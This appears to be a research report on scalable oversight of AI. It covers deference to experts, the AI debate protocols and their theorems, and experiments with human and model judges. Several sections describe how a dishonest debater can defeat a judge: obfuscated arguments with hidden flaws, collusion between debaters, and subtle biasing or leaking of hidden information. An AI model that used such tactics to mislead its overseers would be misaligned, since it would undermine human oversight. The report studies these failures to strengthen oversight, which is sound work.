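Hardwig's argument for deferring to experts does not show that an overseer may rely on an AI output because she finds it convincing. Hardwig requires good grounds for thinking that the expert has carried out the necessary inquiry, and says that a chain of trust must end with someone who has the evidence. A fluent analysis is weak evidence that a model has carried out an inquiry, since models sometimes invent the statistics they cite. Hardwig also allows a layperson to refuse to defer when the expert is biased or acting in bad faith. These suspicions matter more to a layperson than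 to another expert, who can test the arguments directly. Training on reviewers' approval can favour answers that reviewers find believable, and an overseer should treat that as she would treat bias in a human expert.

### How a novice can choose between experts

Hardwig admits that a layperson can usually spot only the more obvious impostors. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, is somewhat more hopeful. He asks how a novice could justifiably trust one of two experts who disagree if she has no confidence in her own opinions on the subject. A person who judges a debate between two AI models faces much the same problem. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence the novice could use, and the last column of the table below applies them to AI.

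| Evidence | With human experts | With AI models |
|---|---|---|
| The experts' arguments | One expert answers every objection and the other cannot | A model may have a ready answer whether or not its claim is true |
| Agreement from other experts | Several experts reached the same view separately | Copies of one model are likely to share its mistakes |
| Assessments of their expertise | Degrees, work experience and ratings by other experts | Test results, if the test resembles the task at hand |
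| Interests and biases | Who paid for the research | What the training rewarded |
| Past track record | Earlier predictions that anyone can now check | Earlier answers that people have since confirmed or refuted |

An expert's argument can justify a novice's belief in two ways. Goldman calls the justification direct if she can see that the premises are true and that they support the conclusion. He calls it indirect if she infers from the expert's performance that the expert is probably competent, and therefore that the conclusion is probably true. For example, one expert in a debate may rebut every point the other makes, while the other rebuts none. The novice cannot judge the rebuttals, but the first expert's superior knowledge may be the best explanation for the one-sided exchange.

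The inference depends on there being no better explanation. Goldman warns that quick and smooth replies are a poor sign of expertise, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses also give them. Such replies are almost worthless as a sign of a language model's expertise, because it can reply at once whether or not it is right. So the engineer learned little about whether the model understood the database when it readily answered each of her dozen questions.

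Agreement has a similar weakness. Goldman compares the chance that two experts would both believe a claim if it were true with the chance that they would both believe it if it were false. The ratio of the two chances is the product of two factors:

[P(X believes it, if true) / P(X believes it, if false)] × [P(Y agrees with X, if true) / P(Y agrees with X, if false)]

Suppose expert X accepts 90% of true claims and 30% of false ones. X's acceptance of a claim then multiplies the odds that it is true by 3. If Y is equally reliable and judges independently, acceptance by both multiplies the odds by 9. But if Y is just as likely to go along with X when X is wrong as when X is right, Y's agreement multiplies the odds by 1 and so adds nothing, even if Y only sometimes follows X. Y's agreement does add evidence if Y listened to X's reasons and looked for flaws that X had not considered.

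Evidence of bias is often easier to find. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A novice doesn't need to understand cancer research to take this difference into account.

Goldman thinks that a track record may be the best evidence. A novice can often judge one without knowing the subject, because many claims become easy to check later. In 2000, only an astronomer could say whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a certain day in 2130, but on that day anyone in the street will be able to see whether there is one. Similarly, a person who cannot repair an air conditioner can tell whether it works after the repair. Goldman adds that the system should recover faster than it would have without treatment.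 That condition matters for the engineer, because a payment service that recovers after a repair might have recovered anyway.

Goldman concedes that track records are often unavailable. A juror, for example, cannot investigate the past testimony of two expert witnesses. Using the other kinds of evidence can also take expertise, such as the ability to tell a serious professional qualification from a worthless one.

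### When the conviction is warranted

An overseer can reasonably rely on a conclusion she cannot justify to others if she reached it by a method with a known, low false acceptance rate that holds even when someone has chosen or written the claim to get it accepted. The primality test qualifies because the limit of 1/4 applies to every odd composite number, including one picked by a cheat, as long as the tester chooses her own random numbers afterwards. Vera's coin toss gives her the same protection.

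A tested track record can also be enough, though it is weaker because it describes an average over past cases. The new case has to resemble the old ones, and the record has to include failures and measure what the reader needs to know. OpenAI's model made progress on 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems it attempted, which shows how often it succeeds, but someone reading a new proof needs to know how often the proofs it offers are wrong. The three withdrawals can't be used to estimate this, because one day was too short for anyone to check 722 manuscripts.

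The engineer's confidence after her conversation with a persuasive model meets neither condition. Suppose the model's analyses are right 90% of the time, and she finds 95% of the right ones and 60% of the wrong ones convincing. Of 100 analyses, she would approve 85.5 right ones and 6 wrong ones, so the share of her approvals that are wrong is:

6 / (85.5 + 6) ≈ 6.6%

If she had approved every analysis without reading it, 10% would have been wrong. Almost all of her justified confidence therefore comes from the model's reliability, and very little from finding the analysis convincing. If she instead reproduced each failure on a spare machine, using a test that passed 95% of the right analyses and 5% of the wrong ones, about 0.6% of the analyses she approved would be wrong.

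In practice she would not know the 60% figure, and it could change without her noticing. Training can make a model more convincing, as it did in the reading experiment by Wen and colleagues, whereas a composite number does not get better at passing the primality test. A false acceptance rate that a company measured on last year's model may be much too low for this year's.

Her company could test the current model on 500 past failures whose causes it has already established. If the model identified the right cause in 490 of them, the engineer would have a good reason to trust its next analysis of a similar failure, even if she had never opened the forty pages. She could give her colleague that reason, and he could check the 500 results himself.

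## What does AI debate assume about its judge?

An overseer who cannot check a model's answer and has no track record to rely on could ask a second model to look for mistakes in it. Debate is a training method based on this idea. Two models argue before a judge who is less capable at the task than either model, and the judge's verdict determines their reward. The judge doesn't need to understand the whole argument but must settle the last small point correctly. The verdict also depends on whether the opposing model tried to find a flaw and was able to, which the judge cannot observe directly.

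### Narrowing a large claim to a small one

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a game between two models. Both see a question and state their answers, which may be the same. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed number, and a human judge decides which model gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, and training rewards each model for winning.

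Suppose two models debate where someone should go on holiday. One suggests Alaska and the other suggests Bali. The first argues that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that a fast-track passport takes only two weeks. The models follow one line of argument to a point the judge can decide, rather than listing every advantage of each place. A model that switches to Hawaii halfway through loses because it has abandoned its original answer.

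In a debate about counting prime numbers, each round halves the range in dispute. Irving and colleagues describe the method for very large ranges, but it works the same way in this small invented example. The judge asks how many primes there are from 0 to 63. The first model, Alice, answers 19, but the correct answer is 18. Alice must split the range in half and give a count for each half. The other model, Bob, says which half is wrong, and Alice must then split that half.

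| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count | Alice's counts for the two halves | Half that Bob challenges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 63 | 19 | 18 | 11 and 8 | 32 to 63 |
| 32 to 63 | 8 | 7 | 4 and 4 | 48 to 63 |
| 48 to 63 | 4 | 3 | 1 and 3 | 56 to 63 |
| 56 to 63 | 3 | 2 | 1 and 2 | 60 to 63 |
| 60 to 63 | 2 | 1 | 1 and 1 | 62 to 63 |
| 62 to 63 | 1 | 0 | 0 and 1 | 63 |

Alice has committed to the claim that 63 is prime, but the judge can see that it is 7 × 9, so Alice loses. The judge has checked six additions and one number instead of 64 numbers. Doubling the range adds only one round, so 30 rounds are enough for about a billion numbers. If Alice had answered 18 and counted every half correctly, Bob would have found nothing false to challenge, so her best way to win is to answer correctly.

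*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar debate about software. One model writes a large change to a program, and the other claims that a function returns a wrong value. The argument narrows to what a library function does, and then to which version of the library the company runs. The judge can look up the version without reading the rest of the code.

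After training, the models can answer questions without debating them. Irving and colleagues also suggest that a reward model could judge most of the training debates to save human time.

### The theorem and what it idealises

The case for debate rests partly on a theorem about which questions a judge can settle. A judge who works alone can answer questions in the class P. A computer can solve these in polynomial time, which means that the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's size. If a model supplies an answer with evidence, the judge can also handle NP, the class of questions whose "yes" answers are quick to check. A reply from a second model extends the range further. Alice can then win if this statement is true:

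there is an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y) = 1

Here q is the question, x is Alice's statement, y is Bob's reply, and H is the judge's decision, with 1 meaning that Alice wins. Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every". The theorem is that if the number of turns can grow polynomially with the size of the question, then for any problem in PSPACE there is a polynomial-time judge for whom optimal play leads to the right answer. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it takes exponentially long, including perfect play in a version of Go with a limit on the number of turns.

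The judge may need to read very little. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) considers a computation made of simple logical operations. Alice writes down the result of every operation, and Bob points to one that is wrong. The judge reads Bob's choice, Alice's result for that operation and its two inputs. For a computation with s operations, this takes about log₂(s) + 3 bits, where a bit is a single 0 or 1. If there are about a million operations, the judge reads 23 bits.

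Both results assume that the debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, and that the judge follows a fixed procedure without mistakes. Irving and colleagues call their complexity arguments "analogies only" and leave it to experiments to show whether debate works with real models and people.

### What a real debate needs

Outside the theorem, debate depends on at least four premises.

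| Premise | What happens if it is false |
|---|---|
| The judge settles the last step correctly | The wrong side can win even if both models argue perfectly |
| An honest debater can find the flaw | Bob knows that Alice is wrong but challenges a step that is right |
| Lying is harder than refuting a lie | Training rewards the better liar |
| The debaters do not collude | Bob avoids the flaw, and the judge sees only correct steps |

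The judge can sometimes decide whether a step in an argument is valid without knowing the terms in it. In one of Irving and colleagues' examples, two models argue about a proof thousands of pages long, in a field the judge has never studied. If the models agree on three statements and dispute only whether a fourth follows, the judge may be able to decide by logic alone. But Irving and colleagues doubt that people are reliably good at this. They also worry about belief bias, the tendency to accept an argument because one already believes its conclusion. If one model opens with a falsehood the judge already believes, the other may be unable to change the judge's mind in a few short statements. Possible remedies include majority votes among several judges, and training or selecting better ones.

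The paper's central claim is that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical question whose answer may differ between settings. Their rules favour the honest side by making debaters commit to their claims. In a small 2018 test with an image classifier as the judge, the honest side won 88.9% of games when the liar had to choose a false label in advance and 74.4% when it did not.

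Because only one model can win, neither gains from helping the other. Rewarding both whenever they seem honest would remove this protection, since they could then collude on a consistent set of lies. Training can also go wrong without collusion. If both models become honest, they may lose the ability to expose lies, and whichever starts lying again will win for a while.

### Oversight without understanding

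A critic of AI debate described a harder case in an online discussion. An inventor shows your boss a box that supposedly produces electricity forever. You say that perpetual motion is impossible, but your boss doesn't know the concept. The inventor plugs something in, it works, and your boss is impressed.

A defender of debate answered that you could break your objection into smaller claims: energy cannot be created, electricity is a form of energy, and the box has no infinite source of it. The inventor would have to dispute one of these claims or deny that together they rule out the box. The debate would then continue on that point alone, until it reached something like the result of an experiment your boss could run. In the defender's view, debate is meant to let the judge oversee a claim well without coming to understand it.

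The critic replied that no practical number of experiments can show a judge that energy is conserved unless the judge has concepts such as potential energy and entropy. A judge without those concepts might ask what energy is and be unable to follow the answer. The defender did not expect such a wide gap between the judge and the models if the judge had unlimited time and explanation, and wanted developers to keep the gap small. The critic thought gaps that wide already exist between people.

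The judge in the prime-counting debate doesn't need to know anything about how primes are distributed, which supports the defender on one point. But the debate works because its last step is a multiplication. The critic's objection applies when the last step requires a concept the judge lacks. If the judge has to learn that concept from one of the debaters, the judge is again relying on how convincing the explanation sounds.

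The defender also conceded that debate fails when you and the inventor both know from theory that the box cannot work, but neither of you knows what is wrong with the inventor's particular argument.

### Arguments with a hidden flaw

That failure had already appeared in experiments with human debaters. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on debates about physics problems. They had fixed several weaknesses in the original rules, such as evasive answers and ambiguous wording. But a dishonest debater could still often build an obfuscated argument, which is a false argument whose flaw neither the judge nor the opposing debater can find.

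Barnes and Christiano give a recipe from formal logic. To argue for a false claim F, Alice picks an unrelated claim A that is as likely to be true as false. She then asserts two things:

1. A is true.
2. If A is true, then F is true.

Exactly one of these is false. If A is true, the second is false, and if A is false, the first is. If Bob doesn't know whether A is true, he cannot tell which to challenge. Alice can split each statement again in a similar way, using new claims. The number of statements doubles each time, so after ten rounds there are 1,024, and still only one is false.

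If an argument has 1,000 steps and one hidden flaw, a debater who knows the argument is wrong but can only guess where has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding the flaw. Otherwise, the judge examines a correct step and rules for the dishonest opponent. If the debater guessed at random in each new debate, it would take 693 debates to have an even chance of finding the flaw.

Primality testing is a more familiar example. A test can show that a very large number has factors without revealing any of them. Suppose Alice claims that such a number has no factor below some value X and none above it. Bob knows that one of these claims is false, but he can't say which without knowing roughly where a factor lies, and that may be far too hard to work out.

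The judge cannot reject every argument of this kind, because honest arguments, such as proofs and physics explanations, can also be long and fail if one step is wrong. A dishonest opponent can object that such an argument probably contains an error without saying where. Checking steps may not settle the matter, since almost every step the judge examines in a dishonest argument is correct, as all of them are in an honest one. Even in some of the honest physics arguments, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a single step to rule for the right side, a requirement Barnes and Christiano consider probably unreasonable.

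They trace the problem to the way experts know things. Experience and a feel for the subject may justify an expert's 90% confidence, even if the expert cannot write out an argument that a layperson could follow and check. An honest debater can likewise know the answer without being able to explain why. It then has to build an argument for the judge that differs from how it reached the answer, and it may be unable to find the errors in that kind of argument.

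The theorem does not cover this case, because it assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, who would find every flaw. Barnes and Christiano conclude that if debaters can run only for polynomial time, the judge can trust answers only to questions in a much smaller class, called MA. For these questions, a model can write out a complete proof of polynomial length, which a judge who may use random numbers can check. Debate could still help with arguments too long for an unaided person to check, but only if they are short enough to search or would still hold despite a few errors.

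### Writing out the whole argument

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) proposes new rules for debate. The rules are "doubly efficient" because the honest debater needs only polynomial time and the judge does only a little work. The honest debater can succeed even against an opponent that uses exponentially more computation.

*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) sets out one version of debate step by step. One debater, Alice, claims that a long procedure, with some steps that need human judgement, would usually end in "yes".

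1. At each step, Alice states the probability that the result is 1 and not 0, given the earlier results.
2. Alice and Bob each contribute a random number. Their combination, together with Alice's probability, determines the result of the step.
3. Bob can stop the debate and claim that Alice's latest probability is wrong.
4. If he does, the judge samples that one step many times and rules for Alice if her probability was close enough.
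5. If Bob never stops the debate, the result of the last step is the verdict.

Without the shared random number, Alice could choose results that each look plausible but would almost never occur together. Irving and colleagues left this problem open in 2018. Similarly, a cheat could pass off 91 as prime in the primality test by choosing convenient "random" numbers.

Alice must write out every step in a form a person could judge, so Bob no longer has to guess where the flaw is. He can estimate each probability himself and stop at the first bad one. This means Alice can't skip most of the argument. In the software example, she would have to document how and why every part of the program works before Bob raised any objection.

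The proof also sets rules that no real overseer could follow as written. In the mildest case Holland and colleagues consider, the judge must detect an error of about a sixth of a percentage point in a single step. Their formula then requires tens of millions of samples, each of which could be a human judgement. These figures are enough for a proof, and a working system might need far fewer samples.

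### Estimating where the flaw might be

Prover-estimator debate is meant to keep the shorter argument without requiring Bob to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, breaks a claim into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, gives a probability that each is true. Alice then chooses one subclaim to examine further and says whether Bob's estimate is too high, too low or about right. The process repeats until the judge can settle a subclaim directly. Alice also earns or loses points depending on whether Bob's new estimates are consistent with his earlier ones.

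The argument with 1,000 steps and one hidden flaw shows why this helps. To keep it simple, suppose all the steps appear in one round. Bob says that the conclusion is false, that exactly one step is wrong, and that each step has a 99.9% chance of being right. If Alice picks a correct step and says his estimate is too low, she gains 1 − 0.999 = 0.001. If she happens to pick the false step, she loses 0.999. Her average gain is:

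0.999 × 0.001 − 0.001 × 0.999 = 0

Alice gains nothing on average from an error she cannot locate either. The general proof shows that Bob always has a strategy whose estimates Alice can hardly tell from the truth, and that he needs only moderately more computation than she does. But developers cannot use the proof to build that strategy, because the construction requires the correct answers. It is not known whether ordinary training would find it.

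Now suppose that all 1,000 steps are right, and a dishonest Bob gives the same estimates. Alice gains 0.001 every time. But a lying Alice also gains 0.001 in 999 debates out of 1,000, so it would take on the order of a thousand debates to see the difference. For this reason, Brown-Cohen and colleagues require arguments to be stable. If each subclaim's answer changes with a probability of at most ε, the conclusion must change with a probability of at most ρ times as much:

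P(conclusion changes) ≤ ρ × ε

In the chain of 1,000 steps, a 0.1% chance of error in each step can make the conclusion certain to be wrong, so ρ is 1,000. A conclusion drawn from many separate studies is more stable. Suppose 200 of 300 studies find that a drug works. About 50 of those 200, or a quarter, would have to be wrong to remove the majority, so ρ is 4.

Training becomes useful after roughly ρᵈ debates, where d is the number of rounds. With five rounds and ρ = 4, that is about 1,000 debates. If Bob instead picked at random from ten subclaims in each of five rounds, he would find a single flaw about once in 100,000 debates.

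In practice, the stability condition excludes the arguments that caused the original problem. A mathematical proof fails if any step fails, so the method has no advantage over random checking for proofs. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) gave a plain account of the first version, and Beth Barnes replied in the comments that it did not solve the examples in her original post. The stability condition prevents false claims from winning, but it also rejects true claims that have no stable argument. This lowers the false acceptance rate and raises the false rejection rate, which is reasonable when a wrong approval does more harm than a delay.

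Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using a proof checker for mathematical subclaims and prover-estimator debate for less exact evidence. But the stability of prover-estimator debate depends on having enough independent evidence. For example, three logs that take their times from the same faulty clock are not independent evidence of when a database failed. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that debate may not work for tasks without clear criteria, because it lacks a good way to combine correlated evidence.

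The guarantee also holds on average, not for every question, and it assumes that the two models have similar abilities. When a reader asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't, Irving replied that the method needs Bob to know what Alice knows. Using the same model for both roles, and letting Bob see Alice's context or internal reasoning, should help.

The main theorem in an earlier version of the theory contained an error caused by its definition of stability. Three co-authors found and fixed the error, and the July 2026 version uses the definition above.

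### Judges who make the same mistake repeatedly

Even perfect debaters cannot help if the judge gets the last question wrong. Random mistakes average out over many debates, but biases that judges share do not. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, in *Confirmation Bias*, warn that human evaluators' biases can cause systematic errors in this kind of oversight. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, lists good human input and a solution to obfuscated arguments among the things debate still needs.

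Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, proposes a partial remedy for cases where people make few mistakes but nobody knows where they are. One debater, Bob, may rewrite a small share of the human answers, say 1%, in whatever way most hurts the other debater, Alice. If both models have unlimited computing power, Alice can win only with an argument that would survive any such set of errors. To stop Bob from rewriting more than his share, the judge can ask a copy of him, saved before the debate, whether he would reject the human judgement on each of a sample of questions.

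How often human judges are wrong depends on which questions they receive. Suppose they are wrong about 1% of the questions they normally receive. A trained debater could steer every debate towards strange questions within that 1%, and then the judges would be wrong every time. Developers can observe which questions trained debaters ask, but they would still have to assume that people answer most of those correctly.

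One reader asked how anyone could measure the error rate on questions with no known answer. Irving suggested comparing ordinary judges with larger teams of experts who have more time, or raising the allowance until the method stops being useful and then lowering it slightly. Another reader objected that if Bob sees the question first, he could use his whole allowance on the few human answers that matter to it, and so defeat true claims as well as false ones.

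### What else the judge comes to believe

A debate can end in the right verdict and still mislead the judge about something else. In an example from Holland and colleagues, a debater proves that a bridge is unsafe but chooses evidence that wrongly suggests the cause was neglected maintenance. The judge was not asked about the cause, and the opposing debater gains nothing by correcting the impression, because the claim in dispute is true.

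The mathematical model uses the doubly-efficient debate rules. Alice shifts each probability she reports slightly up or down, depending on a hidden fact unrelated to the question. A small enough shift barely affects who wins, but someone reading the transcript can combine the shifts to learn more about the hidden fact as the debate goes on. The amount revealed grows at least in proportion to Δ² × T, where Δ is the size of the shift and T is the number of steps, until the transcript has revealed a substantial part of the fact.

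With the smallest constants in the proof, the shift would have to stay below about 1/2,400, so the formula guarantees a large leak only in debates with millions of steps. A debater writing in ordinary language has much more freedom because it can choose which facts to mention and in what order. The model also measures only what the transcript reveals, not whether a judge notices it or comes to believe something false. The bridge example is closer to the paltering in the conspiracy experiments.

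As a partial remedy, Holland and colleagues let Bob challenge a persistent bias as well as a single wrong estimate. The judge averages Alice's errors over a window of recent steps. Averaging over 100 steps can reveal a steady bias about ten times smaller than a single step can, but it gives the judge more to check. This method would not catch a debater who selectively presented true evidence about the bridge, because no individual statement would be biased in the required sense.

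### Would the transcript convince a later reader?

The theorems are about which side wins, not whether the record of a debate would justify the verdict to someone who reads it later. This report's answer to the second question is based on an analysis of the rules, not a published result.

Suppose the engineer who approved a forty-page analysis of a payment failure had judged a debate about it instead. Alice argued that the database was at fault, and Bob challenged her description of one log entry. Her description turned out to be correct, so the engineer ruled for her. A colleague can later read the transcript and confirm the log entry. But this one entry supports the whole analysis only if Bob would have challenged a flaw elsewhere had there been one.

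The more often Bob exposes false claims, the more Alice's win should raise the colleague's confidence. Suppose 80% of Alice's claims are true and true claims always win.

| How often Bob exposes a false claim | Chance that Alice's claim is true after she wins |
|---|---|
| 95% | 98.8% |
| 50% | 88.9% |
| 0.1% (he guesses among 1,000 steps) | 80.0% |

The same transcript could appear in all three cases, even though in the last one the debate adds almost nothing to what the colleague would have believed anyway. If Bob were colluding, the debate would also produce the same kind of record, much as Peter and Vera could have staged their film of the cave. A debate verdict is therefore not generally a transferable justification.

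A win for Bob leaves a stronger record, but it doesn't prove that Alice's total was wrong. Anyone can see that 63 is not prime, so her count contained a false statement. Her total could still have been right if she had included 63 and missed 61. To conclude that the total was wrong, the reader has to assume that Alice would have defended a correct answer correctly.

The debate's rules affect how much a reader can recover from the transcript. Doubly-efficient debate leaves a complete argument, which a patient colleague could check without trusting Bob. In the example from *Debate is efficient with your time*, the judge reads 23 bits, but the record contains all of the roughly one million results, and a computer could check every one. But for the hardest problems in PSPACE, the full argument may be too large for anyone to write down. A single transcript of prover-estimator debate gives a reader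 the least, because the protocol's guarantee is about averages over many debates.

Running the debate again helps only if the new opponent might notice something the old one missed. A copy of the same model may overlook the same flaw. The colleague would learn more if the company planted known errors in 200 analyses and recorded how often Bob led the judge to them. If Bob exposed the errors in 190 of them, the colleague would have reason to take the engineer's verdict seriously, as long as the planted errors were as hard to find as the ones Alice makes when she is trained to win.

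## What have experiments with debate judges found?

In most experiments, judges were more accurate after reading a debate between two models than after reading a single model's argument for an assigned answer. The improvement over judges who had no help was smaller and less consistent, unless the debaters had information the judge lacked. Most researchers recorded the judge's answer and confidence, but few examined the judge's reasons.

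### Hiding a text from the judge

To test debate, researchers need to know the answers to questions that the judge cannot answer. They usually create such questions by hiding a text from the judge. The talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* describes the standard version, in which the debaters, but not the judge, have read a short story of 5,000 to 8,000 words. The debaters argue for different answers to a question about the story and can quote passages, which the judge knows are genuine.

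Researchers measure how often the judge picks the right answer. They often also measure calibration, which is how well the judge's confidence matches that accuracy. A well-calibrated judge is right about 80% of the time when 80% sure. Researchers compare these scores with those of judges who had no help and those of judges in consultancy, where one model, the consultant, argues for one answer and the judge can usually question it. The consultant normally has to argue for the wrong answer half the time.

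That rule makes consultancy easy to beat. Suppose a judge believes the consultant 90% of the time, whether the consultant is right or wrong. The judge's accuracy is then:

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 50%

With a model that is right 95% of the time, the same judge would reach:

0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 86%

The judge accepts 90% of false answers in both cases. A low consultancy score therefore shows that the judge cannot tell right arguments from wrong ones, but it doesn't predict how often the judge would be wrong when using an ordinary model.

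Hiding a text from a judge also differs from giving the judge an argument they can't understand. A judge who hasn't seen a story could answer the question by reading it, and a quotation gives them the missing part in words they understand. The engineer had all forty pages of the model's analysis and still could not tell whether it was right. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) call missing information a poor proxy for a gap in ability.

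### Results up to 2024

In the first experiments, in 2022, Parrish and colleagues had people write arguments about stories hidden from the judges, first in one turn and then in two. Neither version made the judges significantly more accurate.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) reported better results with longer debates between members of a university debating team. Human judges were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% after consultancies. As *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* notes, many of the errors in consultancies arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. In a debate, the opponent can quote the passage the other side leaves out. But debate did not help when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters.

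In 2024, Khan and colleagues got language models to debate well enough to help judges answer questions about a story the judges could not see. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without help. Model judges were right 76% of the time after a debate, compared with 48% without help. Judges became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive, but they became less accurate when a single model, called a consultant, argued for one answer more persuasively.

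The same year, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested debate on nine tasks with weaker models as judges. Debate beat consultancy on every task. But on tasks such as mathematics and logic questions, where the judge saw everything the debaters saw, judges did little or no better with debate than when answering alone. On tasks where only the debaters could see a text, debate did not beat letting the judge read the text.

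In another test, the consultant argued for the answer it would have chosen itself, which is closer to ordinary use. The judge was equally convinced whether that answer was right or wrong. In debates about such answers, the judge rejected many more of the wrong ones, but also a few more of the right ones.

### Judges who already have an opinion

The judges in the 2023 experiment began with no strong view about the stories, but overseers often have a view already. Confirmation bias (the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes) could then affect how they read a debate.

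In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 judges, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. The judges decided whether specific claims about the disease were true, before and after a debate or a consultancy with GPT-4o. The models cited reference sources and took questions from the judges.

Debate raised judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy lowered it from 61.4% to 60.0%. Judges with mainstream views were 15 percentage points more accurate after debates than after consultancies. For sceptical judges the difference was about 5 points, which could be due to chance.

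In the consultancies, a single model often persuaded judges to abandon a correct answer. When judges were right at first and the consultant argued for the wrong answer, 51% ended up wrong. Consultants were more persuasive when they argued for the right answer, and 75% of the judges who were wrong at first then ended up right.

Rahman and colleagues measured calibration with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a judge's confidence and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the judge is right and 0 if not. Lower scores are better, and a judge who always says 50% scores 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies, which is worse than if they had always said 50%.

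Recchia and colleagues studied evaluators who, like most overseers, know which answer the model prefers. In their first study, 192 people discussed difficult questions with a version of GPT-4 that was right on 75% of them. The researchers told participants that the model was usually but not always right. Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. This gave them no overall advantage, but it made them more accurate when the model was wrong. Arguments for both sides had similarly helped people judge claims that GPT-3.5 got wrong.

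In a second study, Recchia and colleagues had people read GPT-4's long answers and let them check the answers online. Online research made participants more confident in the answers, even the wrong ones. Some participants also received GPT-4's guidance on how to research its answers, but the guidance did not help overall. An overseer who has researched a claim online may therefore feel more certain of it without having tested it.

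Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed a 2022 experiment in which people who talked with a model did better than either the people or the model alone. On factual questions, participants who went beyond one turn of conversation were less likely to be right. The benefit may have come largely from people answering what they knew and accepting the model's answer to everything else. Suppose a person knows 20% of the answers and the model gets 75% right:

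0.20 + 0.80 × 0.75 = 80%

Together, the person and the model score five points higher than the model alone, even though the person has not evaluated any arguments. If the model were right 99% of the time, the gain would shrink to 0.2 points.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent test with human judges. Its 507 participants chose between a true and a false statement about a technology such as nuclear fusion or supersonic aircraft. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the arguments, and participants were told not to consult any other source.

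| | Debate (92 people) | Consultancy (80 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before | 41.3% | 51.3% |
| Accuracy after | 57.6% | 48.8% |
| Changed from wrong to right | 19 people | 16 people |
| Changed from right to wrong | 4 people | 18 people |
| Average confidence before (0 to 100) | 58 | 57 |
| Average confidence after (0 to 100) | 68 | 73 |

Accuracy rose after debate partly because the debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing. With so few people, the final nine-point gap between the groups could easily be due to chance. People's changes of mind are better evidence. After debates, they corrected mistakes far more often than they made new ones, while after consultancies they did both about equally often.

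Consultancy increased judges' confidence the most but did not improve their accuracy. Confidence was a better guide to accuracy after debates. Of all the judges who read a debate about a statement, 61% judged the statement correctly, compared with 74% of those who rated their confidence at 75 or more.

Some participants then discussed the debate with other judges for three to ten minutes. Their accuracy barely changed (63.0% to 62.2%), although their average confidence rose from 56 before the debate to 71 after the discussion. Combining three judges' separate votes was about as accurate, with 62.5% of groups right. Among model judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be chance.

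Most participants were unfamiliar with these questions but could understand them, and a short online search would have answered many of them. The researchers wrote the statements themselves and did not have experts verify them.

### Judges who check and judges who summarise

A judge who reads an objection can test it or take the critic's word for it. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, examined the text of model judges' verdicts to see which they did. One model solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, and an equally strong critic agreed or disagreed with the solution and gave reasons. A weaker judge, which could see the problem and the solution, then decided whether the solution was correct. The consultancy version had no critic.

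The researchers scored judges on how well they identified both correct and incorrect solutions, so that a judge could not do well by approving everything. They also reviewed a sample of verdicts to see whether the judges had worked anything out for themselves. The last two columns of the table below cover only correct verdicts.

| Judge and task | Change in score from debate | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
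|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B, programming | +7.3 to +14.0 points, depending on the prompt | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, logic | +14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, logic | +15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-20B, programming | +1.4 points (could be chance) | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3-4B, programming | −0.2 points (could be chance) | 67% | 53% |

Where debate helped, the judges' false acceptance rate fell by 7 to 10 points, and they rejected about as many correct solutions as before. Almost all the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and further rebuttals rarely changed a verdict.

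After a debate, gpt-oss-20B's score and the reliability of its approvals hardly changed, but its verdicts more often summarized what the critic had said instead of including a test that an auditor could repeat. About seven in ten of its correct verdicts contained no check of its own. Someone who looked only at the scores would not notice this change.

The study does not show that checking caused the better results. In the two pairings where debate failed, the critic was also no better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, so the judge had little to gain from it. With only five pairings, Elasky and colleagues could not separate these explanations. A model's written verdict may also leave out what determined it. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) added a mathematics task in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a June rewrite of an online summary, and concluded that debate helps only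 judges above a certain level of ability.

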